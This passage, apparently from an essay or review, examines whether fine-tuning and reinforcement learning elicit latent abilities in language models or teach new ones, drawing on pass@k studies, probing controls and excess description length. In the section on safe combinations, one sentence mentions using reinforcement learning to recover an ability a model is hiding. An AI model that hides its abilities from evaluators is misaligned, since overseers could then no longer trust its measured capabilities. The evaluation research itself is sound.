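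The content of the fine-tuning data can be more informative than its size. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned on fewer than 200 million tokens of short Python exercises. The exercises used only basic libraries (collections of ready-made code). After fine-tuning, the model was also much better at tasks the exercises didn't cover, including intricate algorithms and programs that used external libraries. The developers suggest that fine-tuning may have helped the model reorganise and consolidate what it had learned in pretraining. Their evidence is a comparison of individual examples, which is weaker than a systematic count. But if the exercises never used a certain library, the model can't have learned that library's commands from them, however many exercises there were.

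Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing needed to fine-tune a model for a task might be a natural stand-in for how difficult the ability is to elicit. In terms of the schema, the evaluator reports the smallest budget that makes the claim true, which seems better than choosing a cut-off in advance. Different measures can disagree, though, because going through the same 400 letters a thousand times takes a lot of computing but supplies no new letters. Donoway and colleagues measure another quantity, the number of bits of generalizable information that a model absorbs.

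### An invented comparison with a random start

The triviality argument suggests a control experiment, which is to give the same training to a network of the same design with random weights. Take the base model that wrote eight acceptable replies to 200 Finnish letters. Suppose evaluators fine-tune copies of it, and of the random network, on either 400 letters or 40 million, and then count the acceptable replies to 200 new letters. These scores are invented:

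| Starting weights | No further training | 400 letters | 40 million letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 8 | 170 | 188 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 176 |

Let the threshold *t* be 160 acceptable replies and *p* be 0.9. Suppose also that these scores are the best any method can reach with probability *p* and that many letters, which avoids the problem of untried runs.

Neither network, then, can do the task now. With a budget of 400 letters, at least one permitted run succeeds for the pretrained model, but none does for the random one. With a budget of 40 million letters, or with no limit, at least one succeeds for each. An evaluator who used only the 40-million-letter budget would see both models succeed, with scores only 12 apart, and might conclude that pretraining had contributed little.

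None of these results determines whether the pretrained model *would* succeed if someone trained it further. If the developer's next run is the update on English customer-service conversations, and the updated model writes six acceptable replies, then the claim that it would succeed is false, although 400 letters would have been enough. If the developer could just as easily have chosen an update on Nordic languages, after which the model would write 165 acceptable replies, then the closest worlds are tied, as they were for Bizet and Verdi. In that case the model might succeed, but it is still false that it would.

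Under the comparison with pretraining data, the pretrained model counts as capable based on the run with 400 letters, but it would also count as capable based on the run with 40 million. If each letter and its reply come to about 150 tokens, 40 million of them make six billion tokens, which is 0.3 per cent of a pretraining run of two trillion. The only reason the random network does not count as capable is that it has had no pretraining to compare with. If it were pretrained on two trillion tokens of random characters, it would presumably still know no Finnish and still need something like 40 million letters to learn to answer them. But six billion tokens is far less than two trillion, so it too would count as capable, even though it had learned everything it knew about the task from the letters. Needing little training data relative to pretraining therefore does not by itself show that an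 ability was latent.

The comparison at 400 letters is more useful. The two networks have the same design and received the same letters, so the difference between 170 and 0 must come from their starting weights. Pretraining gave the model something that 400 letters can't supply, but not necessarily the ability to answer letters in Finnish. A model pretrained on Estonian, which is closely related to Finnish, would probably also learn faster than the random network, and few people would say it could answer Finnish letters all along. A random network has none of the skill's ingredients, so to find out whether the model already had the whole skill, an evaluator would need to compare it with models that have some of them.

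### Whose ability it is

The fine-tuned copy scored 170. To use that score as evidence about the original, the evaluator has to consider whether the two are the same model. They are not by Harding and Sharadin's definition, since fine-tuning changes the weights.

If David Lewis had taken Finnish lessons, he would have been the same person afterwards, and there would have been no untaught Lewis left to examine. But a developer who fine-tunes a copy of a model still has the original file, which answers letters as badly as before. It would be confusing to say that the original can now do the task. The original is a good starting point for a certain training run.

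Harding and Sharadin say that if someone can fine-tune a model to do a task with very little computing compared with its original training, this is "indirect evidence" that the original model already had the ability. They add that limited fine-tuning might be a practical alternative to searching for the best prompt.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the model would have been to succeed after so little training if the original had lacked the ability. Suppose that a model with the full skill would nearly always pass after training on 400 letters, and that a model with only the ingredients would pass half the time. A success then roughly doubles the odds that the original had the full skill rather than only the ingredients, which is helpful but far from conclusive. If models with only the ingredients would almost never pass, the same success would be strong evidence of the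 full skill.

The evidence can't be direct, because the training changes the model being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a similar difficulty with a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live when a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, even though it is now dead. Similarly, fine-tuning on 40 million letters gives the random network an ability to answer letters that it didn't have when the training began.

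### From worked examples to full fine-tuning

Several methods fall between fine-tuning, which would usually be said to give a new model, and writing a prompt, which wouldn't. Putting worked examples in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. So does using a learned prompt, which is a set of numbers that the developer finds by training. The developer feeds them into the network ahead of the user's text, where the numbers representing words would normally go. In a network that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a learned prompt of 20 positions has 81,920 numbers to adjust. These numbers need not correspond to any words, so a user couldn't type them.

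An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while keeping the original weights fixed. One common type uses 65,536 new weights to correct a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of nearly 17 million original ones. In full fine-tuning, the developer may change every weight in the network.

For Harding and Sharadin, worked examples clearly count as background conditions, since they are just more tokens in the input, while full fine-tuning gives a new model. A learned prompt is harder to classify, because it changes no weights but isn't a list of tokens either. Adapters of the type just described are harder still. The developer can keep the adapter in a separate file or add its corrections to the original weights, and the resulting network computes the same function either way, apart from rounding. It would be strange if that choice affected which model has an ability.

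Harding and Sharadin's principle for such cases, the fixed point perspective, is that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. An evaluator who tries a dozen adapters on the same weights would then count the adapters as background, while a company that always uses the same adapter could count it as part of its model. This is a sensible way to decide what to call "the model", but it makes the boundary depend on what evaluators happen to vary, so it can't also determine whether the training elicited an ability or taught one.

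Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who proposed the Master Key Hypothesis, distinguished latent abilities from absent ones by whether they require explicit training. They compared the internal activity of a base model with four billion weights, Qwen3-4B-Base, with that of its post-trained version, which its developers had trained further. They then converted the difference into a form that suited the larger Qwen3-14B-Base and added it at each layer while that model ran. Without further training, the larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions rose from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent. Its post-trained version scored 67.8 per cent.

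They report that the method works better when the ability is more strongly represented in the target model, and they conclude that it amplifies abilities that pretraining had left dormant. That may well be right, but the difference they added came from the developers' training of the smaller model. They also chose the strength of the intervention by trying various settings on a separate set of questions. An evaluator who counts only the training of the target model would record a budget of zero, although the method depended on a trained model, a set of prompts and a search.

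The same point applies to prompts. If the model accepts very long prompts, an evaluator could include all 400 Finnish letters and their replies in one. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, if the unchanged model then reliably answered new letters, and its replies were genuine attempts, it would count as able to answer letters in Finnish. If she instead fine-tuned a copy on the same 400 letters and got the same result, she would have only indirect evidence that the original model could do so. Yet in both cases the letters may have supplied some of the Finnish the model used.

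## Latent ability as something the model already produces, if rarely

An evaluator can look at what the base model produced before it was trained on the 400 letters, when they could not have supplied any of its Finnish. It replied acceptably to eight of 200 letters. One could say that the model had the ability all along, and that training only made the good replies more common, if it has a 4 per cent chance of success on every letter. It would then have an 87 per cent chance of answering any given letter acceptably at least once in 50 tries. But if it always succeeds on the same eight letters and never on the others, more tries won't help.

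Li and Liu develop this idea in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a finite budget. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set. Much of their argument rests on a formula for how training changes the probabilities of a model's responses.

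### How training reweights a model's responses

For a given prompt, let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the base model gives response *y*, *q*(*y*) the probability that the trained model gives it, and *R*(*y*) the reward. Many reinforcement learning methods look for the *q* that maximises

> Σ *q*(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β Σ *q*(*y*) ln [*q*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the trained model moves away from the base model, and β determines how heavily the developer penalises such movement. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each *q*(*y*) to zero:

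> *R*(*y*) − β (ln [*q*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)] + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for *q*(*y*), and collecting everything that doesn't depend on *y* into a constant *Z*, gives

> *q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds, and a response with a probability of zero stays at zero.

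Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). A model that is right once in a thousand tries has odds of 1 to 999. To be right nine times in ten, it needs odds of 9 to 1, which are 8,991 times higher, so 1/β has to be ln 8,991, or about 9.1. Training with a fairly ordinary-looking penalty can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Yet before any training, the model's pass@1000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 sampled answers is correct, was already 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

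Li and Liu write supervised fine-tuning in the same form. If the examples contain response *y* with probability *p*demo(*y*), then fitting them perfectly gives the same result as training with a reward of β ln [*p*demo(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)]. This reward grows without limit as *p*₀(*y*) approaches zero, which Li and Liu treat as the boundary between elicitation and creation.

### Four regimes

A language model gives almost every string a probability above zero. If training created an ability only when the right response had a probability of exactly zero beforehand, hardly any training would create one. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce in practice.

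The behaviours also have to be kinds of response rather than particular strings. If a model gives each token of a 300-token solution a probability of 0.8, it gives that exact solution a probability of about 10⁻²⁹, although it may solve the problem every time in different words. The relevant probability is the total for all acceptable responses.

Li and Liu distinguish four regimes. In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the model already produces the behaviour reliably and the training examples contain plenty of it. Much training in tone and format falls into this regime, where supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have similar effects.

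In *tail reweighting*, the behaviour is rare but appears if someone samples often enough, as with the model that is right once in a thousand tries. Li and Liu think people are especially likely to mistake this for creation because the score can rise so much. They add that reinforcement learning can beat ordinary fine-tuning here merely because it uses a checker to find the rare successes. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model on successes the same checker found.

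*Barrier-crossing discovery* concerns behaviours that depend on a series of unlikely steps, such as a long piece of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 5 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting them all right in one attempt is about 10⁻²⁶. If a checker confirms each step before the model moves on, the model needs about 20 tries per step, or 400 in all. Rewarding only the final answer won't help a model that never reaches it, but search, tools or rewards for useful intermediate steps may.

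In the *unsupported* regime, the model gives the behaviour zero probability. Language models hardly ever do that, so it makes more sense to read this as a probability too small for the behaviour to appear within any realistic budget. Li and Liu think a model could still gain such behaviours, but only if the developer brings in something new, such as more data or stronger pretraining.

In the 20-step problem, an evaluator's verdict on whether training created the ability depends heavily on the search budget. If she allows the original model only ordinary sampling, she will say that training with a step checker created the ability. If she allows it the step checker too, she will say that the solution was accessible all along. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the sampling method, the means of evaluation and the computing budget as well as on the model. Anyone who claims that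 training created an ability therefore has to state a search budget, much as anyone who makes a claim about further training has to state a training budget.

### Finding an answer and being told it

Accessible support depends on how hard it is to find a behaviour by searching through the model's outputs, which is different from how much information the training had to supply. Suppose we ask a model for the three-digit combination of a safe it has never come across, and it guesses at random. Its success rate is 0.001 and its pass@1000 is 63 per cent. Rewarding correct guesses, with 1/β at 9.1, would raise its success rate to 90 per cent. By Li and Liu's criterion this is tail reweighting, so the training elicited an ability that was already accessible. But the model had no information about the combination before training and learned it from the rewards.

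Suppose the combination has 30 digits. The success rate is 10⁻³⁰, so finding the combination by sampling takes about 10³⁰ draws, or some 30 trillion years at a billion draws a second. The formula still has a solution, and 1/β only needs to rise to about 71. But a reinforcement learning run has to draw a correct answer before it can reward one, and this run almost certainly never will. Researchers meet the same limit when they use reinforcement learning to recover an ability that a model is hiding. A single demonstration supplies the answer immediately. Picking out one of 10³⁰ possibilities takes log₂(10³⁰), or about 100, bits of information, roughly as much as a computer uses to store 13 characters of plain text.

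A model can therefore need a long search to find an answer but little information to learn it. Each extra digit multiplies the search by ten but adds only 3.3 bits. A model can also need little search but a lot of information. If it guesses at a million unrelated yes-or-no questions, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting any given question right at least once in ten tries, but teaching it all the answers takes a million bits. Excess description length, the measure that Donoway and colleagues propose, measures the information rather than the search.

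Accessible support is a useful concept for someone who has a model and a way to check its answers, because it separates a search that takes a thousand draws from one that takes 10³⁰. It is a poorer guide to what the weights contained before training, because it doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a rarely used skill.

### Base models at a thousand attempts

Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards enables models to solve problems they could not solve before. In this kind of training, a program checks each of the model's answers, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on code, and the model gets a reward if the answer is correct. Developers have used this method to make models much better at mathematics and programming.

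Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from each model, with the same prompts and no worked examples. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level questions, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

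Longer training widened the gap. These are the percentages of competition problems that a 7-billion-weight model solved, on problems it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it can already produce, and that the base model's abilities limit those of the trained model. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as its own more typical ones, although this check covered only two problems.

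The conclusion is slightly stronger than the figures support. When Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model with six different algorithms, three of the resulting models finished very slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on the same competition problems, and all six did on an easier set. A moderate amount of training seems to leave the range of solvable problems roughly unchanged, and the clear losses come with further training.

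They got a different result for a model whose developers had fine-tuned it on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model stayed well above the base model throughout the comparison. In Li and Liu's terms, supervised fine-tuning enlarged the accessible support here and reinforcement learning didn't. People who think of fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery would expect the opposite.

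*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a more recent study of the network's internals, concludes that this kind of training improves a model's behaviour by changing its final output probabilities, while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same. This fits with reweighting, but those representations are only one thing that training might have changed.

### Problems gained and problems lost

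Liu and colleagues replied to this kind of pessimism in 2025 with ProRL, a method for training much longer. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Invisible Leash?* that Liu's team argues base models keep up with trained ones only in areas that pretraining covered well, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand a model's reasoning elsewhere.

In ProRL, the developer resets the reference model from time to time, so the penalty measures distance from the model as trained so far rather than from the original. Applying the reweighting formula twice with the same rewards multiplies the original probability by exp(*R*/β) twice, which is the same as halving β. With enough resets, the penalty no longer keeps the model near its starting point.

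Wu and colleagues compared two 1.5-billion-weight ProRL models with the model they were trained from, using up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, a ProRL model solved 96 per cent at the first attempt and the starting model solved only 12 per cent. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them, which makes this a clear case of tail reweighting. But on three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried, so Liu and colleagues appear to be right about some tasks.

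Across all 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model with a very low success rate on a question may get it right in one batch of samples and not in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the surplus of losses is real. Nobody can tell from the totals how many of the 48 gains are real.

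Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same set of problems. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 41 per cent of questions with one attempt, compared with 36 per cent for the fine-tuned model, but 55 per cent with 256 attempts, compared with 67 per cent.

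Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 score can hide new abilities. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, its success rate is probably near one in eight, and its pass@256 is then so close to 100 per cent that more training on that problem can't raise it. That training still makes the model's answers less varied, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. On this account, pass@256 would tend to fall whether or not the model was learning anything new.

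To look for new abilities, Chen and colleagues picked 265 problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 attempts. It solved 43 of the 70 exactly once and only three of them five or more times. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a problem's success rate hadn't changed and the attempts before and after training included five correct answers in total, the chance that all five came after training would be about 3 per cent. With one correct answer, the chance would be 50 per cent.

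Repeated success can also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues report that 68 of the problems were counted as solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints. But if the model's success rate on a problem stays at 1 in 256, the problem has a 37 per cent chance of looking unsolved at first, and then a 63 per cent chance of looking solved in each later batch. A simple control would be to draw 256 new answers from the base model for each of the 265 problems and count how many it now solves. In any case, by the end of training the gains had shrunk to 38 problems and the losses had reached 152.

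Their other experiment is more persuasive. They trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so training could only make wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version, which also uses problems with a few successes, raised pass@256 from 53 to 63 per cent on the 2025 AIME. That is only three more problems out of 30, from a single training run, and the scores on two larger benchmarks barely changed.

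*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers report the final score along with how many problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer does. It also separates keeping rare correct solutions, making reliable ones more reliable, and finding new ones, which a single reward for correct answers tends to mix up. This would make the dispute easier to settle. The comparisons so far mostly cover models with at most 32 billion weights, and the results may not carry over to leading developers' much larger models and training runs.

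### When a lucky guess counts

Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in 1,000, as often as the model guessing the three-digit combination. With 1,024 tries per problem, a random guesser would find the right answer to about 64 per cent of the problems, and with 8,192 tries, more than 99.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues report that with 8,192 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent and a ProRL model 83.3 per cent, so a random guesser would probably have beaten both if only the final answer counts.

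Many of the models' correct answers surely come from correct reasoning, but with this many attempts, a difference of three problems out of 30 means little unless somebody reads the solutions. Guessing also tends to favour the model with more varied answers, and Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made some models' final answers less varied. A model that gives many different wrong answers will sometimes reach the right one by chance, which can't happen if it gives the same wrong answer thousands of times. The trained model can therefore appear to have lost the ability to solve a problem that neither model could really solve.

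Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's rare correct answers came from valid reasoning. They read its correct solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, those where fewer than 5 per cent of its answers were right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. On the AIME, they first removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer correctly without any reasoning. The base model had solved seven of the hardest remaining problems, and they found valid reasoning for five, with one more unclear. The trained model had solved six, and they found valid reasoning for four. These checks show that the base model's rare successes often come from valid reasoning, but the samples are too small to show which model has more such successes.

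The evidence from programming is better, because a program that passes every test is unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there, so guessing can't explain the whole effect. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the original missed.

One success in a thousand attempts shows that the base model can produce a solution, provided the answer is hard to guess or somebody has checked the reasoning. It doesn't show that the model can solve the problem reliably, which Harding and Sharadin require for an ability. And someone who can't recognise the correct answer will get little use out of it when it comes with 999 wrong ones. Failures are even weaker evidence that the model can't produce a solution. After *n* failures in a row, one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the success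 rate is below about 3/*n*.

### Combining skills the model already has

Much of the argument for new abilities is about combining existing ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can acquire a new skill during reinforcement learning by combining skills it already has, such as applying one operation to the result of another. They use made-up operations on strings of letters, so the model can't have learned them in pretraining. The released data include reinforcement learning problems at levels 1 and 2 and a test set at level 8, so the tests can go far beyond the combinations used in training.

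Other experiments found that models can handle combinations beyond those they met in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The trained models could handle more numbers than they had met in training, and new structures of expression, though they still had trouble with some lopsided structures.

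But a model that has the separate skills often can't combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69 per cent on each, yet almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems. A model with the individual skills didn't improve at all unless it had already seen worked examples with two parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues. A possible explanation is that a model without any examples almost never completes a long chain, which leaves nothing to reward, whereas it sometimes completes a chain of two by chance. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but that training on individual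 skills may not be enough for combining them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, nevertheless found that training models on single operations can teach them to combine those operations. They invented algebra-like systems, including a coded form of navigation and a set of Rubik's cube moves, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on sequences of two to five. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 per cent had a success rate of at least one in eight after training, and the average success rate on that 22.6 per cent was 60 per cent. This task was probably easier to generalise to than *OMEGA*, because its sequences repeat the same kind of operation, whereas *OMEGA* problems require two different skills at once.

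Their explanation is mostly that the success rates for the steps multiply. If a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets five in a row right with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. At 70 per cent per step, the probability is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. More than doubling the success rate on each step thus makes the model about 70 times more likely to solve the whole problem. The measurements support this explanation, since the models' success on whole problems correlated fairly strongly with the product of their success rates on the steps.

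The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, and no multi-step answer ever earned a reward, so the formula gives no reason to expect multi-step answers to improve. They improved because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, and what it learns on one can help on another. To predict the effects of training, an evaluator has to know how training generalises, which she can't learn from the base model's probabilities on a given problem.

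Wang and colleagues count the result as a new capability, although they grant that the training may not have given the model any new knowledge. They treat a problem as beyond the base model if 128 attempts all fail, but 128 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 2.3 per cent. At the rate of 0.0024 in their own example, 128 attempts would produce at least one correct answer about 27 per cent of the time, and 1,000 attempts would do so about 91 per cent of the time. An evaluator who sampled 1,000 attempts would probably have found the solution in the base model, and by Li and Liu's criterion she would say that the same training had only elicited it.

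## Latent ability as something a little information unlocks

To find out whether 400 Finnish letters taught a model an ability or drew out one it already had, an evaluator could measure how much information the model took from them. If it took very little and improved a great deal, most of what it now uses must have come from somewhere else, and the obvious source is its original weights. Counting how many attempts the model needs doesn't measure how much its training had to supply.

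Researchers studying the internals of language models had already faced a smaller version of this problem. As a language model processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers for each word, called its internal state. To find out what the states contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a word from its state, such as whether the word is a noun or a verb. The language model's weights stay fixed. If the probe is right 97 per cent of the time, the states may contain the grammar, or the probe may have learned the grammar from its own training examples and used the states only to identify each word.

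### Probes and random tags

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the states preserve everything in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the states. Hewitt and Liang propose comparing it with accuracy on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 grammatical tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

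They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The linear probe only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the state, whereas the others have a layer of hidden units in between:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear one by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by more than 21 on the random ones. It memorises so well that its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of a model's layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but those on the second were more selective, possibly because individual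 words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used the relevant structure or something else, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains in a review of the field, so it doesn't show that the states lack the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that scored 74 per cent on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was unusually selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe itself. That doubt seems justified, because states that make each word easy to identify will help any probe to memorise the tags.

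More recent controls target whatever the experimenters suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could predict success from a state's position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control.

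A probe can also detect information in a model that the model's answers don't show. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on four models identified which capabilities a request called for with 92 to 95 per cent accuracy. Classifiers given only the text scored 83 to 86 per cent, so the probes didn't need the models' internal states for much of their accuracy. But on a deceptive test set, the probes scored 58 to 62 per cent and the text classifiers less than 39. When the models were given four worked examples and asked to name the capabilities, they were 25 to 38 points less accurate than the probes on the main test. These results suggest latent knowledge, though the probes were trained for the task and may have supplied some of the skill.

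### Measuring the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure of how much a probe has to learn. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the internal states for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of *p*, a good code needs −log₂ *p* bits to send it. A tag with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one sixteenth takes 4.

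At first they have no trained probe, so Alice sends a small batch of tags uncompressed, at about 5.5 bits each for 45 possible tags. They both train identical probes on that batch and use them to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far before each new batch. If the states make the tags easy to learn, the number of bits per tag falls quickly and the whole message is short.

The training set has about 950,000 tags, which would take more than 5 million bits to encode without any learning. With the states from ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96,000 bits and the random tags 515,000, though the probe's accuracies were fairly close at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. With ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent against 93.7), because a word's random tag never depends on context and its real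 tag sometimes does. The real tags still took fewer bits, 173,000 against 302,000.

Voita and Titov got similar results from a different code, in which Alice sends a compressed version of the probe's weights first. They conclude that learning from few examples and learning with a small probe both reflect how strong the regularity in the data is.

ELMo computes its states from the text, so they can't contain more information about a tag than the text does, but they can make that information easier to use. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes a definition of information by Xu and colleagues that captures this by counting only what an observer with limited computing power can use. People who ask whether an ability is latent in a model's weights are usually asking about information in this sense.

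### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning, where the developer trains the model itself instead of a separate probe. Their measure, excess description length or EDL, is

> EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on it, measured as −log₂ of the probability the model gives the correct answer. *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples from the same source, and *n* is the number of training examples.

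Alice and Bob now start with identical copies of the base model and agree on a training method. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's current predictions, Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it. They repeat this for each remaining answer. Because their copies always match, Bob ends up with Alice's fine-tuned model without her sending any weights. If the method calls for more passes through the data, Alice doesn't need to send anything more, since Bob already has the answers.

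The sum of the losses is the length of Alice's message. The second term is how long the message would be if she used the finished model to send *n* new answers. We subtract it because some of the message encodes details that nobody could learn to predict. For example, there are many good replies to a Finnish letter, and even a native speaker couldn't guess the exact wording of the next one in the data.

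Suppose a task has 16 possible answers and the developer has 1,000 examples. A model that guesses evenly has a loss of log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Model A's loss is 4 bits on the first example, 1 bit on the second and 0.1 on the other 998, where it gives the correct answer a probability of about 93 per cent. Model B's loss falls evenly from 4 bits to 0.1 over the whole set. Both finish with a loss of 0.1 on new questions. The table adds a model that trains on random answers and another that already knew the task:

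| | Message (bits) | *n* × *L* (bits) | EDL (bits) | Fall in loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 104.8 | 100 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Model B | 2,050 | 100 | 1,950 | 3.9 |
| Random answers | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Already able | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B improve by the same amount, but B absorbs about 400 times as much information. The last two rows show why EDL is not enough on its own. It is zero both when there was nothing to learn and when the model already knew the answers. Donoway and colleagues therefore compare EDL with the gain in performance, and count a small EDL with a large gain as a sign of elicitation. A simple way to compare them is to divide EDL by the fall in loss. By this measure, Model A absorbed about as much information as 1.2 questions could supply at the starting loss, and Model B about as much as 500.

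EDL can also be negative if training leaves the model worse at new questions than it was during training. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL isn't negative on average as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse. Training for too long can break this condition.

The choice of test questions also matters. If one question in 100 concerns a dangerous procedure, and training lowers the loss by 4 bits on each of those, the average loss falls by just 0.04 bits. An evaluator worried about that procedure should calculate EDL on questions about it alone.

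### Formats, facts and rules

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show how EDL should behave as the training set grows. In elicitation, they expect EDL per example to fall steadily, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. In teaching, they expect it to rise at first.

The paper models teaching as collecting a full set of coupons by getting a random one each day. Suppose a task involves 100 separate facts, each example covers one at random, and knowing a fact saves 4 bits. After 10 examples, Alice has sent about 38 bits. But the model knows fewer than 10 of the facts, so its average loss on new questions is still about 3.6 bits. Subtracting ten times that loss from the bits sent leaves an EDL of about 1.9 bits, or 0.19 per example. EDL per example peaks at about 1.2 bits after 179 examples. After 1,000 examples, the model knows nearly all the facts, the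 rest of the data are redundant, and EDL per example is down to 0.4 bits.

The paper's main text links the accelerating part of this curve to the approach to full coverage, which takes about 520 examples on average for 100 facts. But by the formula in its appendix, total EDL accelerates only for the first 100 examples. An evaluator looking for signs of teaching should therefore include some quite small training sets.

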